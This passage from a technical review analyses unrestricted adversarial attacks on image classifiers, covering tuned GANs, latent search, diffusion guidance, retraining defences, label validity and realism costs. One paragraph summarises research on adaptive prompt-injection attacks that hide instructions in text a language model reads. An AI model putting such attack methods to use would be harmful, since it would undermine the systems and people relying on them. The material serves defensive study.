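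The real generator was probably much better than this. In the main experiments, 80% of the untargeted images that fooled the classifier kept their intended label. Label validity was probably lower in the retraining rounds, because the generator had far less opportunity to recover its realism. Those rounds used an attack rate of 0.4, which gives about 2,000 attack steps and 3,000 ordinary ones in 5,000 steps. The main untargeted attack used a rate of 0.1 and ran for 45,000 steps, with about 4,500 attack steps and 40,500 ordinary ones. Even if label validity fell to 50% in the retraining rounds, a fooling rate of 80% would still mean 40 real mistakes per hundred images.

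The classifier trained for 300 steps on latent-search images from a single generator, so it may have learned that generator's quirks instead of how to read unusual digits. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) warn in *The Robust Manifold Defense* that too many examples from a latent search can make a classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts, until it does no better than chance on real images. They settled on training with one batch of 50 image pairs from the search after every five passes of ordinary adversarial training.

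### What a matched experiment would need

A fairer comparison would start both attacks from the same pretrained generator and the same classifier. After each round, the defender would add the same number of examples from each attack to a separate copy of the training set, mix in the same real digits, and train one classifier on each copy for the same number of steps. Both attacks would get the same computing time, including time spent on tuning and failed searches. People would label a random sample of examples from every round without knowing which attack produced each one. The experimenter would also track both classifiers' accuracy on real test digits.

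Running each attack on both classifiers would be the most informative step. If the reachable-set argument is right, the classifier trained on latent-search images should resist a new latent search but still be easy to fool with a tuned generator. A third attack could use a second fixed generator, trained from another random start. If this attack fooled the same classifier nearly as often as the tuned generator did, the attacker's advantage would come from having a new generator, and tuning it against f would add little.

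### Evidence that training on a fixed generator works

In 2021 Poursaeed, Jiang and three co-authors reported in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* that a classifier can learn to resist a fixed generator and also become slightly more accurate on clean images. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of clean images and adversarial images made with the StyleGAN attack on style and noise variables. They kept only adversarial images that fooled the classifier within ten steps, to avoid unrealistic ones, and changed different groups of layers separately for variety.

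They also trained classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' latent search. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Attack and images | Clean images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, LSUN (scenes) | 88.9% → 89.5% | 0.0% → 78.4% |
| StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ (faces) | 95.7% → 96.2% | 0.0% → 83.6% |
| StyleGAN, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 76.4% |
| Latent search, MNIST | 99.5% → 98.2% | 12.8% → 84.5% |
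| Latent search, SVHN | 97.8% → 96.4% | 14.9% → 86.4% |
| Latent search, CelebA | 98.0% → 96.9% | 16.2% → 85.9% |

The last three rows support Dunn and colleagues' result for latent search, since other researchers also found that training on its images helps a great deal. But the classifiers still got about one adversarial image in seven wrong. If a new search succeeded in 15.5% of attempts, as the MNIST figure would suggest, the attacker would need between six and seven attempts on average for each success, so retraining would slow the attack but not stop it. It is also unclear whether the adversarial test images came from a new attack on the retrained classifier or from the attack on the original one. If they came from the attack on the original, a new search might succeed more often.

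Stutz and colleagues offer an explanation for the gains on clean images. They distinguish perturbations that leave the set of realistic images from changes that stay within it, such as removing the tail of an 8. Mistakes on images changed in the second way are ordinary failures to generalise, so training on such images should also improve accuracy on real test images, and in their experiments it did. However, the gains in the table are only about half a percentage point, and part of them may come from having more training images.

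Training on the latent-search images, by contrast, raised the error rate on clean MNIST digits from 0.5% to 1.8%. Poursaeed and his co-authors blame the term that makes two classifiers disagree, but that term would have had no effect on MNIST if they used Song and colleagues' settings. Wrong labels seem a more likely cause. People agreed with the intended label for 99.2% of the StyleGAN images but for only about 85% to 91% of the latent-search images, so training on the latter would have taught the classifier many wrong labels.

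Jalal and colleagues' test is cleaner because they clearly ran the attack again after training. The attack searches for pairs of latent codes that produce nearly identical faces but very different responses from a gender classifier. This avoids most of the labelling problem, since two nearly identical faces should usually have the same label, whatever that label is. Before training, the classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of the pairs that were close enough to count. After 10,000 training steps, the figure in a new search was only 22%. The remaining disagreements were also milder, because the classifier had become less confident about borderline faces.

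Neither group tested its classifier against a generator tuned afterwards to fool it, so these results don't show that the classifiers would resist one. Both defences make the classifier more accurate on the images that one set of generator weights can produce, but a tuned generator can produce images slightly outside that set. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary perturbation attacks move images almost perpendicularly away from the set of realistic images, so a classifier trained within that set may still make many mistakes just outside it.

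In the 2021 results, the LSUN classifier was 78.4% accurate under the StyleGAN attack it had trained on, but between 28.9% and 52.3% accurate under four attacks it had not seen, which recoloured, distorted or perturbed images. It still did better overall than the other defences in the comparison. A classifier trained against PGD was 56.7% accurate under PGD and 6.3% under the StyleGAN attack. These figures give only a rough idea of how quickly protection can weaken, because none of the unseen attacks tuned a generator.

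### Testing a defence with an attack designed for it

Research on perturbation attacks has produced many defences that seemed to work until someone attacked them properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the designers had tested their defences with attacks meant to be adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen and reduced accuracy well below the published figures. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. They conclude that each defence needs its own attack and that designing it can't be automated.

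They tested only attacks with a distance limit, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that limit. They repeatedly found that if the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples, the trained classifier won't resist a stronger attack. The StyleGAN defence has this weakness, because its training set excludes any image that takes more than ten steps to find.

The principle also weakens part of Dunn and colleagues' comparison. Their 300-step result shows that a classifier can learn to resist latent search with one generator and one set of search settings. An attacker who saw the search failing could let it run longer, add pixel noise or use another generator. The tuned attack is also limited, because it responds automatically to the new classifier, with the same loss and starting point every time. A person could probably improve on it, so, leaving aside the doubt about labels,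 its success after 30 rounds if anything underestimates what tuning can do.

Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, also retrained a classifier against an attack that changes a generator's weights. They started from a real photograph and found a latent code from which StyleGAN-XL roughly reproduced it. They then held the code fixed and tuned the weights until the picture fooled the classifier, stopping if it drifted too far from the photograph. They made 50,000 such pictures, trained an ImageNet classifier on them, and attacked it again using 3,000 other photographs. Its accuracy under attack rose from 57.7% before the training to 60.2% after it.

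This gain of 2.5 percentage points amounts to only 75 photographs. The weak result may reflect the training procedure more than the attack, so it may not show that retraining fails against tuned generators. The same procedure did no better against PGD, where accuracy rose from 2.4% to 3.0%, even though adversarial training is known to work against PGD when done well. Christensen and colleagues appear to have made all their training pictures in advance instead of renewing them as the classifier changed.

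Retraining the attacker's generator doesn't always restore the attack. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) repairs classifiers that an attacker can fool by adding one small pattern to any image. GAP, an attack that trains a generator to make such patterns, succeeded only 1.1% of the time on average against a repaired classifier. GAP is restricted to small patterns, and each has to work on many different images, so a retrained generator has few new patterns to find. An unrestricted generator can produce a much wider range of images, which is why Dunn and colleagues think it unlikely to run out of new examples.

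Recent work on language models suggests another explanation for its repeated success. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) concerns attackers who hide instructions in text that a language model will read. The researchers trained an attacker against a model and added its attacks to the defender's training data. Those attacks then succeeded less often, but the defender was no better at resisting strategies held out from training. The attacker had settled on only two templates, so the defender learned rules too narrow to stop other attacks.

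A tuned image generator could do the same, especially because GANs tend to lose variety. If the 80,000 images in each round are mostly variations on a few odd digits, the classifier may learn a narrow correction each time and keep making similar mistakes that the next generator can exploit. The supply of new examples would then look endless mainly because the classifier learned so little from each batch. A defender could test this by tuning several generators in each round, perhaps one for each wrong label, and checking whether the next attack takes longer to succeed.

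### Diffusion models and the missing experiment

The general picture has changed little since 2020. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), new defences still tend to fail once someone designs an attack for them. Adversarial training holds up better than most defences, but it does not protect against kinds of attack that the defender did not train for.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that diffusion models make adversarial training more effective on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The diffusion model supplies extra training pictures, and its internal features also help the classifier learn. However, the paper measures resistance to small perturbations, not to pictures that a diffusion model generated to fool the classifier.

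Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment in 2025 or 2026 that retrains a classifier on unrestricted examples from a diffusion model and then attacks it again. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose to leave most defences for image models out of their survey, so it can't settle whether such an experiment exists.

The GAN results may not carry over to diffusion models. A diffusion model that adds fresh noise can in principle produce almost any image, so retraining f can't remove every mistake the model can reach, only make the remaining ones harder to find. Guided sampling might therefore work against a retrained classifier about as well as a tuned GAN does, without any change to the diffusion model's weights. But plain guidance often fools f with faint patterns, which adversarial training handles fairly well. Retraining might stop those attacks and force the attacker to look for visible changes,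 as NatADiff does, which are more likely to change the true label.

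## Do the generated images keep their intended label?

A visible change can make a classifier wrong, but it can also turn the picture into something else. The fooling rate counts both outcomes as successes. A better measure is

valid success = fooling rate × label validity,

which is the share of all generated images that show the intended class and that f gets wrong. It leaves out one kind of real mistake, where the attacker asks for a 3, people read an 8 and the target classifier f answers 5, so it slightly understates how often f errs.

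### How a few bad drawings can dominate

An image is off-label if people don't see the intended class in it. Suppose a generator draws 10,000 images, of which 100 are off-label, and f labels those 100 the way people do. Suppose f also mislabels 194 of the other 9,900. The program counts a success whenever f's label differs from the intended one, so it records 294 successes, of which only 194, or 66%, are valid. The other 34% are the generator's errors, even though only 1% of its images are off-label, because the program keeps every off-label image and discards almost all the others.

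If q is the share of off-label images and e is f's error rate on the rest, then

label validity = e(1 − q) / (e(1 − q) + q).

With the generator fixed, a more accurate classifier makes label validity worse:

| Real mistakes by f | Apparent successes | Label validity |
|---|---|---|
| 980 | 1,080 | 91% |
| 194 | 294 | 66% |
| 97 | 197 | 49% |
| 20 | 120 | 17% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% |

The row with 20 mistakes is plausible, since Dunn and colleagues put the test error of the best MNIST classifiers of the time at about 0.2%.

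Retraining may have worked better than the accuracy figures suggest. The classifiers that Poursaeed, Jiang and three co-authors trained on latent-search images still assigned about one digit in seven a label other than the intended one. But about 15% of the digits that Song and colleagues made didn't match their intended label, so most of the remaining "errors" could be correct answers. This comparison is rough, because the classifiers had also trained on some of the wrong labels.

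### What the published rates measure

Papers use "success rate" for several different quantities. The table sorts some of the figures from earlier sections.

| Attack | Published figure | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search, certified MNIST classifier | 88.8% | label validity |
| Tuned GAN, same classifier | 80% | label validity |
| Tuned BigGAN, ImageNet | over 99% | fooling rate |
| AT-GAN, adversarially trained MNIST classifier | 91.4% | fooling rate |
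| Diffusion model trained on altered digits | 93.6% | fooling rate |
| NatADiff, ImageNet | 96.9% to 99.6% | fooling rate |
| Search with a diffusion model, pizza | 63 of 100 starting images | valid success |

AT-GAN's 91.4% therefore doesn't show that it beats latent search, at 88.8%. An attack can have a label validity of 88.8% even if few of its attempts succeed, and it can have a fooling rate of 99% while generating only images of the wrong class.

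Dunn and colleagues make a similarly mismatched comparison between their 80% and the 8.34% that Sharif and colleagues reported for whole digits, which appears to count failed attempts. A more informative result is that only 0.83% remained after a filter kept the digits that people could probably read. This suggests that about nine in ten of the recorded successes were hard to read.

### How people labelled the early attacks

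Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and took the majority answer as the true label. Workers saw ten images at a time and could choose any class, or "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. In a trial on real MNIST digits, the majority answer matched the official label 99.6% of the time, so the labeling method adds very little error.

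The majority vote hides some disagreement, since all five workers gave the same answer for only about 40% to 55% of the adversarial images, depending on the dataset. Under the unanimity rule of the birds-and-bicycles contest, at most that share would count as keeping their intended label. Some of the disagreement is probably due to carelessness, and the share of unanimous answers on real digits would show how much.

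Only about half of the 1s generated against the two certified classifiers kept their label. The next lowest rate was for 7s, at about 81% for both classifiers, and the highest was for 8s, at over 96%. Excluding the 1s would raise the overall rate from 86.6% to 90.8% for one classifier and from 88.8% to 92.3% for the other.

The selection effect is one possible explanation. If f rarely misclassifies a clear 1, most searches that start from such an image fail, and the program keeps restarting until f assigns a label other than the intended one. The rarer f's real mistakes are, the larger the share of final images that won't match their intended label. The digit's shape may also matter, since a 1 is a single stroke, with few ways to change it without drawing something else.

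Dunn and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk, with 100 judgements for each pair of intended and wrong labels. They accepted only workers with good records, mixed in images with known labels, set a minimum time per question and hid a check in the instructions. These measures led them to reject about 10% of the work. They appear to have counted each judgement separately rather than taking a majority vote. If one answer in twenty were careless, a true validity of 84% would be measured as about 80%, while a majority vote among five workers would remove nearly all of that error. Part of the gap between their 80% and the 88.8% for latent search may therefore come from the labelling.

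An attack's settings also affect how many images keep their intended label. In Dai and colleagues' user study, the share of latent-search digits that judges marked as wrong was about three times what Song and colleagues found.

### Did tuning make the labels better?

Dunn and colleagues also had workers label images from the same generator before tuning, again keeping only those that f misclassified in the way the attack required. Label validity was 66% for untargeted attacks and averaged 58% for targeted ones, compared with 80% for both after tuning.

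The selection effect is a simpler explanation for the higher label validity after tuning than the generator drawing the intended digit more reliably. Suppose the invented generator above is the untuned one, with 294 apparent successes in 10,000 images, 66% of them valid, and that tuning raises both its fooling rate and its label validity to 80%. It now produces 8,000 apparent successes, of which 6,400 are valid and 1,600 are off-label. The off-label share of all images has risen from 1% to at least 16%, even though label validity has risen from 66% to 80%.

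If the tuned generator fooled f about 5% of the time, it would draw as many off-label images as the untuned one, since 20% of 500 successes is 100. At any higher fooling rate, it draws more. Tuning still raises valid success from 1.9% to 64%, so an attacker may not mind the extra off-label images. They are a serious problem for a defender who wants to train on the generated images, because one in six now has the wrong label.

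Label validity is higher, at 90%, against a classifier with no defence. That fits this explanation, because a classifier that is easier to fool makes more real mistakes for each off-label image.

The comparison is good evidence that tuning produces many more real mistakes, but not that it makes the generated images keep their intended labels more often. People would also have to label the images that f got right to test that.

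### Is a disagreement usually the classifier's fault?

The theoretical argument of Song and colleagues that f is probably at fault when it disagrees with the intended label rests on their Proposition 1. This concerns a matrix with m inputs and n outputs, whose entries are independent random numbers, none larger in size than K. If each input shifts by at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

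4εK · √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ))/n) + εKm.

Near any point, a network behaves roughly like a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each output responds to each input. The bound is about 112εK for a generator with 100 inputs and 784 output pixels, and about 1,610εK for a classifier with 784 input pixels and 10 output scores. Song and colleagues therefore expect the classifier to be less stable than the generator.

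The proposition is true but adds nothing to a much simpler bound. The change in each output is a sum of m terms, none larger than εK, so no output can change by more than εKm. This holds for any matrix with bounded entries, random or not. The proposition's bound is εKm plus a positive amount, and the number of outputs affects only that unnecessary addition. The proposition therefore shows only that a function with more inputs has a higher bound, here 784εK compared with 100εK.

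A better version of the argument would support Song and colleagues' conclusion for random networks. If the weights are independent and centred on zero, a shift in the inputs can line up with the weights of one output but not with those of hundreds of outputs at once. When outputs greatly outnumber inputs, the average change therefore grows more like √m than m.

Trained networks depart from the assumptions in ways that matter:

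- The responses of neighbouring pixels are not independent. When a stroke moves, many pixels change together, which is how a generator draws strokes at all.
- Bounded weights are a mild assumption, but the comparison needs roughly the same K for both networks. Adversarial training reduces a classifier's response to small changes, and these attacks often target classifiers trained that way.
- An average over pixels says little about the class. If closing the gaps in a 3 turns 20 of 784 pixels from black to white, the average change is under 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people now see an 8.

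The human study supports the conclusion better than the argument does. In that study, the classifier f was at fault in most cases overall, but not in attacks on Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier with the digit 1.

Tuning the generator removes the limited theoretical support for expecting its images to keep their intended label. A tuned generator's weights depend on f by design, and turning a 3 into an 8 is one way to lower f's score for the 3. The attacker also changes all of the generator's weights instead of a hundred latent numbers, so by the proposition's logic the generator now has the higher ceiling. Dunn and colleagues warn that the correct label may change when the attack term dominates, although their 80% result shows that the error was still usually f's.

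### What software testers found

Software engineers face the same problem when they generate test inputs for a classifier, because a correct prediction looks like a bug if the image doesn't match its intended label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five test generators on images that a classifier had misclassified. They used one intended class per dataset, the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and "pizza" for ImageNet, with 100 images per tool for the digits and 20 for pizza. Two people from a pool of 220 labelled each image, and Riccio and Tonella excluded images when the two disagreed about whether the image belonged to the domain.

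They measure separately whether people recognise any class from the dataset in an image and whether that class is still the intended one. Each cell below gives the share of images in which people recognised a class, followed by the share of those images that kept the intended class.

| Tool and what it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, faint pixel noise | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
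| DeepXplore, lighting and patches | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DeepJanus, a line drawing of the digit | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |
| Sinvad, the latent code of a generative model | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations, a generator's internal features | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |

On MNIST, the two tools that use a generative model produced recognisable digits almost every time, but only a little over half were still 5s. On SVHN, Sinvad's images looked like house numbers, but only about 6 of 67 showed a 5.

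The 9% probably overstates the damage. DLFuzz adds noise that is meant to be imperceptible and should hardly ever change a digit, yet only half of its SVHN images kept their label. Some of the starting images must have been hard to read already, and labels for the unaltered images would have shown how many. The ImageNet figures are based on very few images. The two assessors agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20, and its 83% is 5 out of 6.

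The two automatic checks that Riccio and Tonella tried did not catch the problem. They flag images unlike the training data, and both accepted all of Sinvad's SVHN images. Such checks can detect whether an image looks like a house number, but not whether it shows the digit the tester asked for.

Maryam and colleagues used almost the same labelling method, with 364 people, in their comparison of three generators under one search. The earlier table gave only the images that kept their class. Adding the steps before that shows how much a fooling rate can hide. These are the counts for the diffusion model with the larger changes, from 100 starting images each:

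| Images | Misclassified | Recognised as some class | Intended class kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The search succeeded from every starting image that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the fooling rate was 100% in all five rows. Label validity ranged from 4% to 86%. It was lowest for the two most accurate classifiers, as expected from the selection effect, but the GAN's results don't show this pattern. Stable Diffusion's difficulty with small digits is probably part of the reason for the low validity. An image counted as recognised only if both people agreed, which also lowers the validity figures.

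### How recent diffusion attacks check labels

The newer attacks differ widely in how they establish the true label. Collins and colleagues compute NatADiff's success rate by comparing the classifier's prediction with the class in the prompt. In their user study, people saw the true class 91% of the time. If the images in that study were typical of the ones that fooled the classifier, about 88% to 91% of attacks would both fool the classifier and keep their intended label, which is still a very strong result.

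However, that study used only easily recognised classes. Collins and colleagues point out that when NatADiff targets a similar class, it often produces confusions between related dog breeds. Most people can't name the breed in an ordinary photograph, let alone in one that has features of another breed, so for many classes, labels from untrained workers would be weak evidence of whether an image kept its intended label.

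Collins and colleagues also give an example of a misleading success rate. When they attacked ViT-H, a large and accurate classifier, and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, the resulting pictures had heavy artefacts. Averaged over nine classifiers, these pictures succeeded more often (73.2%) than those aimed at a similar class (69.7%), but Collins and colleagues say that the damage to the images inflated the higher rate. A picture that no longer shows its intended class will count as a success against nearly every classifier, however good.

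Chen and colleagues used no human labellers. They assumed that each altered image kept the label of the original photograph, and reported how similar the two images were. This is reasonable for small changes, but similarity is a poor guide to class when two classes look alike. For example, turning a van into a minibus may take fewer changes than repainting the van. They acknowledge that runner-up guidance, which gave them their strongest attack, can alter an image's content.

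Beerens and Higham measured accuracy against the class named in the prompt. By that measure, the untuned model's pictures of a cassette player had a fooling rate of 58% even without an attack. We can't tell from that rate alone whether the classifier or the image generator caused the errors.

A second classifier isn't a reliable substitute for people in checking labels. If it shares f's weaknesses, it will give a real adversarial example the same wrong label as f does, and the check will wrongly reject the example. It may also return the intended label for a damaged image that people can't read, so the check will wrongly accept the image. When Song and colleagues used a second classifier to steer the search, they still had people label the results.

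### Labelling the images before filtering them

Nearly all of these studies collect human labels only for images that fooled f. When many of those images don't match their intended label, we can't tell whether the generator often produces the wrong class or f is accurate enough that few correctly generated images fool it. A better test would have people label a random sample of all the images each attack produces, including those that don't fool f.

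An experimenter could take 10,000 images each from the untuned generator, a latent search and the tuned generator, all with the same intended labels and the same target classifier. Five people would label each image blind, with "none of these" as an option. Real test images would be mixed in at random to measure the labellers' error rate. The samples need to be this large because, if 1% of images are off-label, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 of them, give or take about 20.

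This test would be most useful on images from the thirtieth round of Dunn and colleagues' retraining experiment. If only a few per cent of them show the wrong digit, the classifier was still making real mistakes. If half do, much of the generator's apparent resistance to retraining came from drawing the wrong digit.

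## How much realism does a stronger attack cost?

An image can keep its intended label and still look fake. This matters to an attacker whose images must pass human inspection, and to a defender who wants training images that resemble those the classifier will receive in use.

Most papers report that images look worse as the attack gets stronger. Mathematically, a stronger attack must change how often the generator produces each image, but this need not make any single image look worse.

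### Measures of realism and their blind spots

The most direct measure of realism is a spotting test, in which people try to pick out a generated image among real ones. The results depend on how hard people try. Dunn and colleagues offered workers a bonus that nearly doubled their pay for each image they identified correctly.

The other common measures are automatic. The Inception Score uses Inception, an ImageNet classifier, and is high when Inception assigns confident labels to individual images and many different labels across the whole set. Its logarithm is the average amount of information, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), that an image provides about its Inception label. The score doesn't compare generated images with real ones, so a generator that repeated one convincing picture per class would get a nearly perfect score.

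The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does make that comparison. It passes both sets of images through Inception, records 2,048 internal features for each image, and summarises each set by the mean m and covariance matrix C of those features. Then

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, but the absolute value means little, especially for small sets. The 1,000 unaltered photographs that Chen and colleagues attacked have an FID of 57.8 against their reference set, so an attack that scores 60 has added only about 2.

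FID also rises for reasons unrelated to attacks. In *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, raising the ordinary classifier-free guidance scale from 1 to 10 increased a baseline model's FID by 31.5.

Perceptual similarity metrics compare an altered image with its original. LPIPS measures the distance between the two in a neural network's features, with 0 for identical images. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, with 1 for identical images. Neither works for an image made from scratch, and both give worse scores to changes that look natural, such as repainting a van.

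Some scores rate a picture without comparing it to a reference image. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, one such aesthetic score averaged 4.99 for real photographs and 5.39 for images from their strongest attack, so it doesn't measure whether someone has altered a picture.

Several of these measures also rely on neural networks much like the ones under attack. A faint pattern that fools the target classifier f may shift Inception's features too, which would raise FID even if people saw nothing wrong.

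### The least that an attack must change

Let P be the distribution of images that a generator ordinarily produces, and let p be the share of those images that already fool f. An attack changes the distribution to Q and the share to q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far the attack has moved the distribution.

Divide the images into those that fool f and those that don't. For an image that fools f,

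Q(x)/P(x) = (q/p) · Q(x | fools f)/P(x | fools f),

and the same holds for the other group with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over images drawn from Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q·K₁ + (1 − q)·K₂.

K₁ is the divergence between Q and P within the group that fools f, and K₂ is the divergence within the other group. Neither can be negative, so

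KL(Q‖P) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The table gives this minimum in nats.

| Share that already fools f | To reach 50% | To reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| 0.01% | 3.91 | 9.21 |

The bound applies to every attack that changes what a generator produces, including tuning, latent search and guided sampling. It also gives the earlier figure of about 4 for AT-GAN's distance from real data.

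Draw-and-discard attains the minimum. If a generator draws 10,000 digits and 100 of them fool f, the attacker can discard the other 9,900. Each remaining digit is 100 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is ln 100 = 4.61. The remaining digits are unaltered outputs of the original generator. An observer could detect the change only by knowing which digits f gets wrong, and a defender with that knowledge would already have used it to fix f.

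The remaining digits might still look worse on average, since a classifier probably makes more mistakes on odd-looking ones. Some may also show the wrong digit. If label validity is 50%, only 0.5% of the original images are valid successes, and a distribution of only those images has a divergence of 5.30.

Retraining f raises the minimum by lowering p. When p = 0, the minimum is infinite for any q above zero, so no reweighting of the generator's images can succeed and the attack has to leave the reachable set. Leaving it doesn't have to make the images less realistic. If a generator has only learned to produce upright sevens, a slanted seven is outside its reachable set but may look just as real.

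### What people noticed in the early attacks

Song and colleagues compared latent search with PGD on the two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. They raised PGD's limit on how much each pixel could change until its success rates were close to those they reported for latent search. People were then shown an adversarial digit beside a real one and asked which was fake.

| Classifier's designers | PGD images spotted | Latent-search images spotted |
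|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

People could usually spot both kinds of digit, since guessing would give 50%, but the digits from latent search fooled them more often. This suggests that a newly drawn digit is less conspicuous than a heavily altered one. It doesn't show how much the search reduced realism, because Song and colleagues report no such test of the GAN's ordinary digits.

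Dunn and colleagues ran the same two-image test on digits from a generator tuned against Kolter and Wong's classifier. People spotted 76% of them, about the same as for latent search. In a harder test, workers tried to pick out one generated digit from among nine real ones. After tuning, 50% of the generated digits went undetected, compared with 53% before. If the digits had been indistinguishable from real ones, 90% would have gone undetected.

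With roughly 1,000 judgements behind each figure, a gap of 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the test used only the untuned generator's digits that the classifier had misclassified. It therefore compares tuning with draw-and-discard, and it shows that tuning produces far more fooling digits of about the same quality. It does not show whether the untuned generator's ordinary digits looked better than either set of fooling digits.

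When Dunn and colleagues attacked a classifier with no defence, 60% of the tuned generator's digits went unnoticed. The distortion bound may explain this, since a classifier that is easier to fool requires a smaller change.

BigGAN, the photograph generator, lost much more realism. Tuning it against an ImageNet classifier typically cut its Inception Score from 70 to 12, which Dunn and colleagues describe as a drop from slightly better than the best generators of mid-2018 to the level of the best of mid-2017. Equivalently, the information an image provided about its Inception label fell from 4.25 nats to 2.48.

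Part of this loss may be invisible to people. Tuning trains BigGAN to produce images that one ImageNet classifier mislabels, and those images may well make Inception less certain too. But a fall this large probably also reflects visible damage. BigGAN also had little time to recover realism, with around 100 tuning steps or fewer. The MNIST generator had 45,000, most of which trained it only for realism. Dunn and colleagues speculate that much longer tuning would have recovered some of BigGAN's image quality.

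### The energy needed to steer a diffusion model

For guided sampling, the size of the change can be calculated step by step. As noted earlier, guidance amounts to changing the fresh noise in each denoising step, here from n to n + u, where u is the push measured in units of that noise. Shifting a Gaussian by u gives a divergence of ½‖u‖² from the original, and the steps add up:

divergence between steered and unsteered sampling = average of ½ Σ‖u‖².

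The right-hand side is called the control energy. *DPAC* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves the continuous-time version of this equality. The equality gives the divergence between whole paths from noise to image. The divergence between the final images cannot be larger, because different paths may end at the same image.

Combining this with the distortion bound gives a minimum energy. Raising the fooling rate from 1% to 100% takes at least 4.61 nats, whatever steering method the attacker uses. Spread evenly over 40 steps, that is a push of length 0.48 per step. The fresh noise in a Stable Diffusion latent code of 16,384 numbers has a typical length of 128, so in principle a very small amount of steering is enough.

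Lee and colleagues also derive a bound on FID, which has the form

√FID ≤ K · √energy + a small error,

where K is a constant and the FID is between steered and unsteered images. This is an upper bound on the loss of quality. It guarantees that gentle steering does limited damage, but strong steering might do none at all, so the result doesn't prove that a successful attack has to lower quality.

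Their method, DPAC, changes the direction of the push. At every step a diffusion model provides a score s, which here means the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable most quickly. DPAC takes the classifier's gradient w and removes the part parallel to s:

w′ = w − (w·s / s·s) s.

For example, if s = (0, 2) and w = (3, 4), then w′ = (3, 0). The reasoning is that moving the image along s makes it more or less typical, while moving it at right angles to s barely changes its probability.

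This protects individual images better than it protects the distribution. In a round cloud of points that is densest in the middle, for example, the score always points to the centre. If every point moves north around its own circle, it always moves at right angles to the score, but the points still pile up in the north. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is an approximation. Their ideal version would leave the whole distribution unchanged to first order. But by the distortion bound, an attack that leaves the distribution unchanged also leaves the fooling rate unchanged, so the method can work only because the projection falls short of that ideal.

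The DPAC paper tested its method on 1,300 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, with ResNet-50 as the target, and compared it with the paper's own version of AdvDiff, which uses the whole gradient. Both methods steered only the last 40 of 200 sampling steps.

| Guidance strength | AdvDiff: success | FID | Energy | DPAC: success | FID | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 10 | 50.1% | 35.74 | 3.38 |
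| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 40 | 97.9% | 34.58 | 13.50 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 160 | 100% | 33.90 | 54.02 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 35.09 | 337.61 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 4,000 | 99.6% | 44.89 | 1,350.43 |

At the highest strength, AdvDiff's images degraded into corrupted colours and textures, while DPAC's kept their structure. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between 69.37 and 44.89 to the projection.

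The energy columns suggest a simpler explanation. They are a practical proxy for the control energy, because both methods rescale each push and the exact equality then no longer holds. The squared lengths of forty pushes sum to 40η² if every push has length η, and to 13.504η² if the lengths grow evenly from 0 to η. These two formulas reproduce all ten energies in the table. AdvDiff therefore seems to have pushed at full strength throughout, while DPAC built up gradually, although the paper describes the same gradual schedule for both.

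If so, comparing them at the same nominal strength is unfair to AdvDiff. At an energy of 1,350, linear interpolation between AdvDiff's last two results gives an FID of about 43, slightly better than DPAC's 44.89. The gradual schedule alone would also produce the energy saving of about 66%, which the paper presents as confirming the theory. DPAC may still help at lower strengths, but its best FID there is only 0.76 lower than AdvDiff's.

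The table is better evidence that all the serious damage to realism came from strengthening the attack on images that already fooled the classifier. AdvDiff succeeded every time at strength 1, and its FID didn't rise until somewhere between 2 and 5. Between strengths 0.5 and 2, its FID improved slightly, but its Inception Score worsened, falling from 33.3 to 30.7.

### Varying the guidance on LiDAR scans

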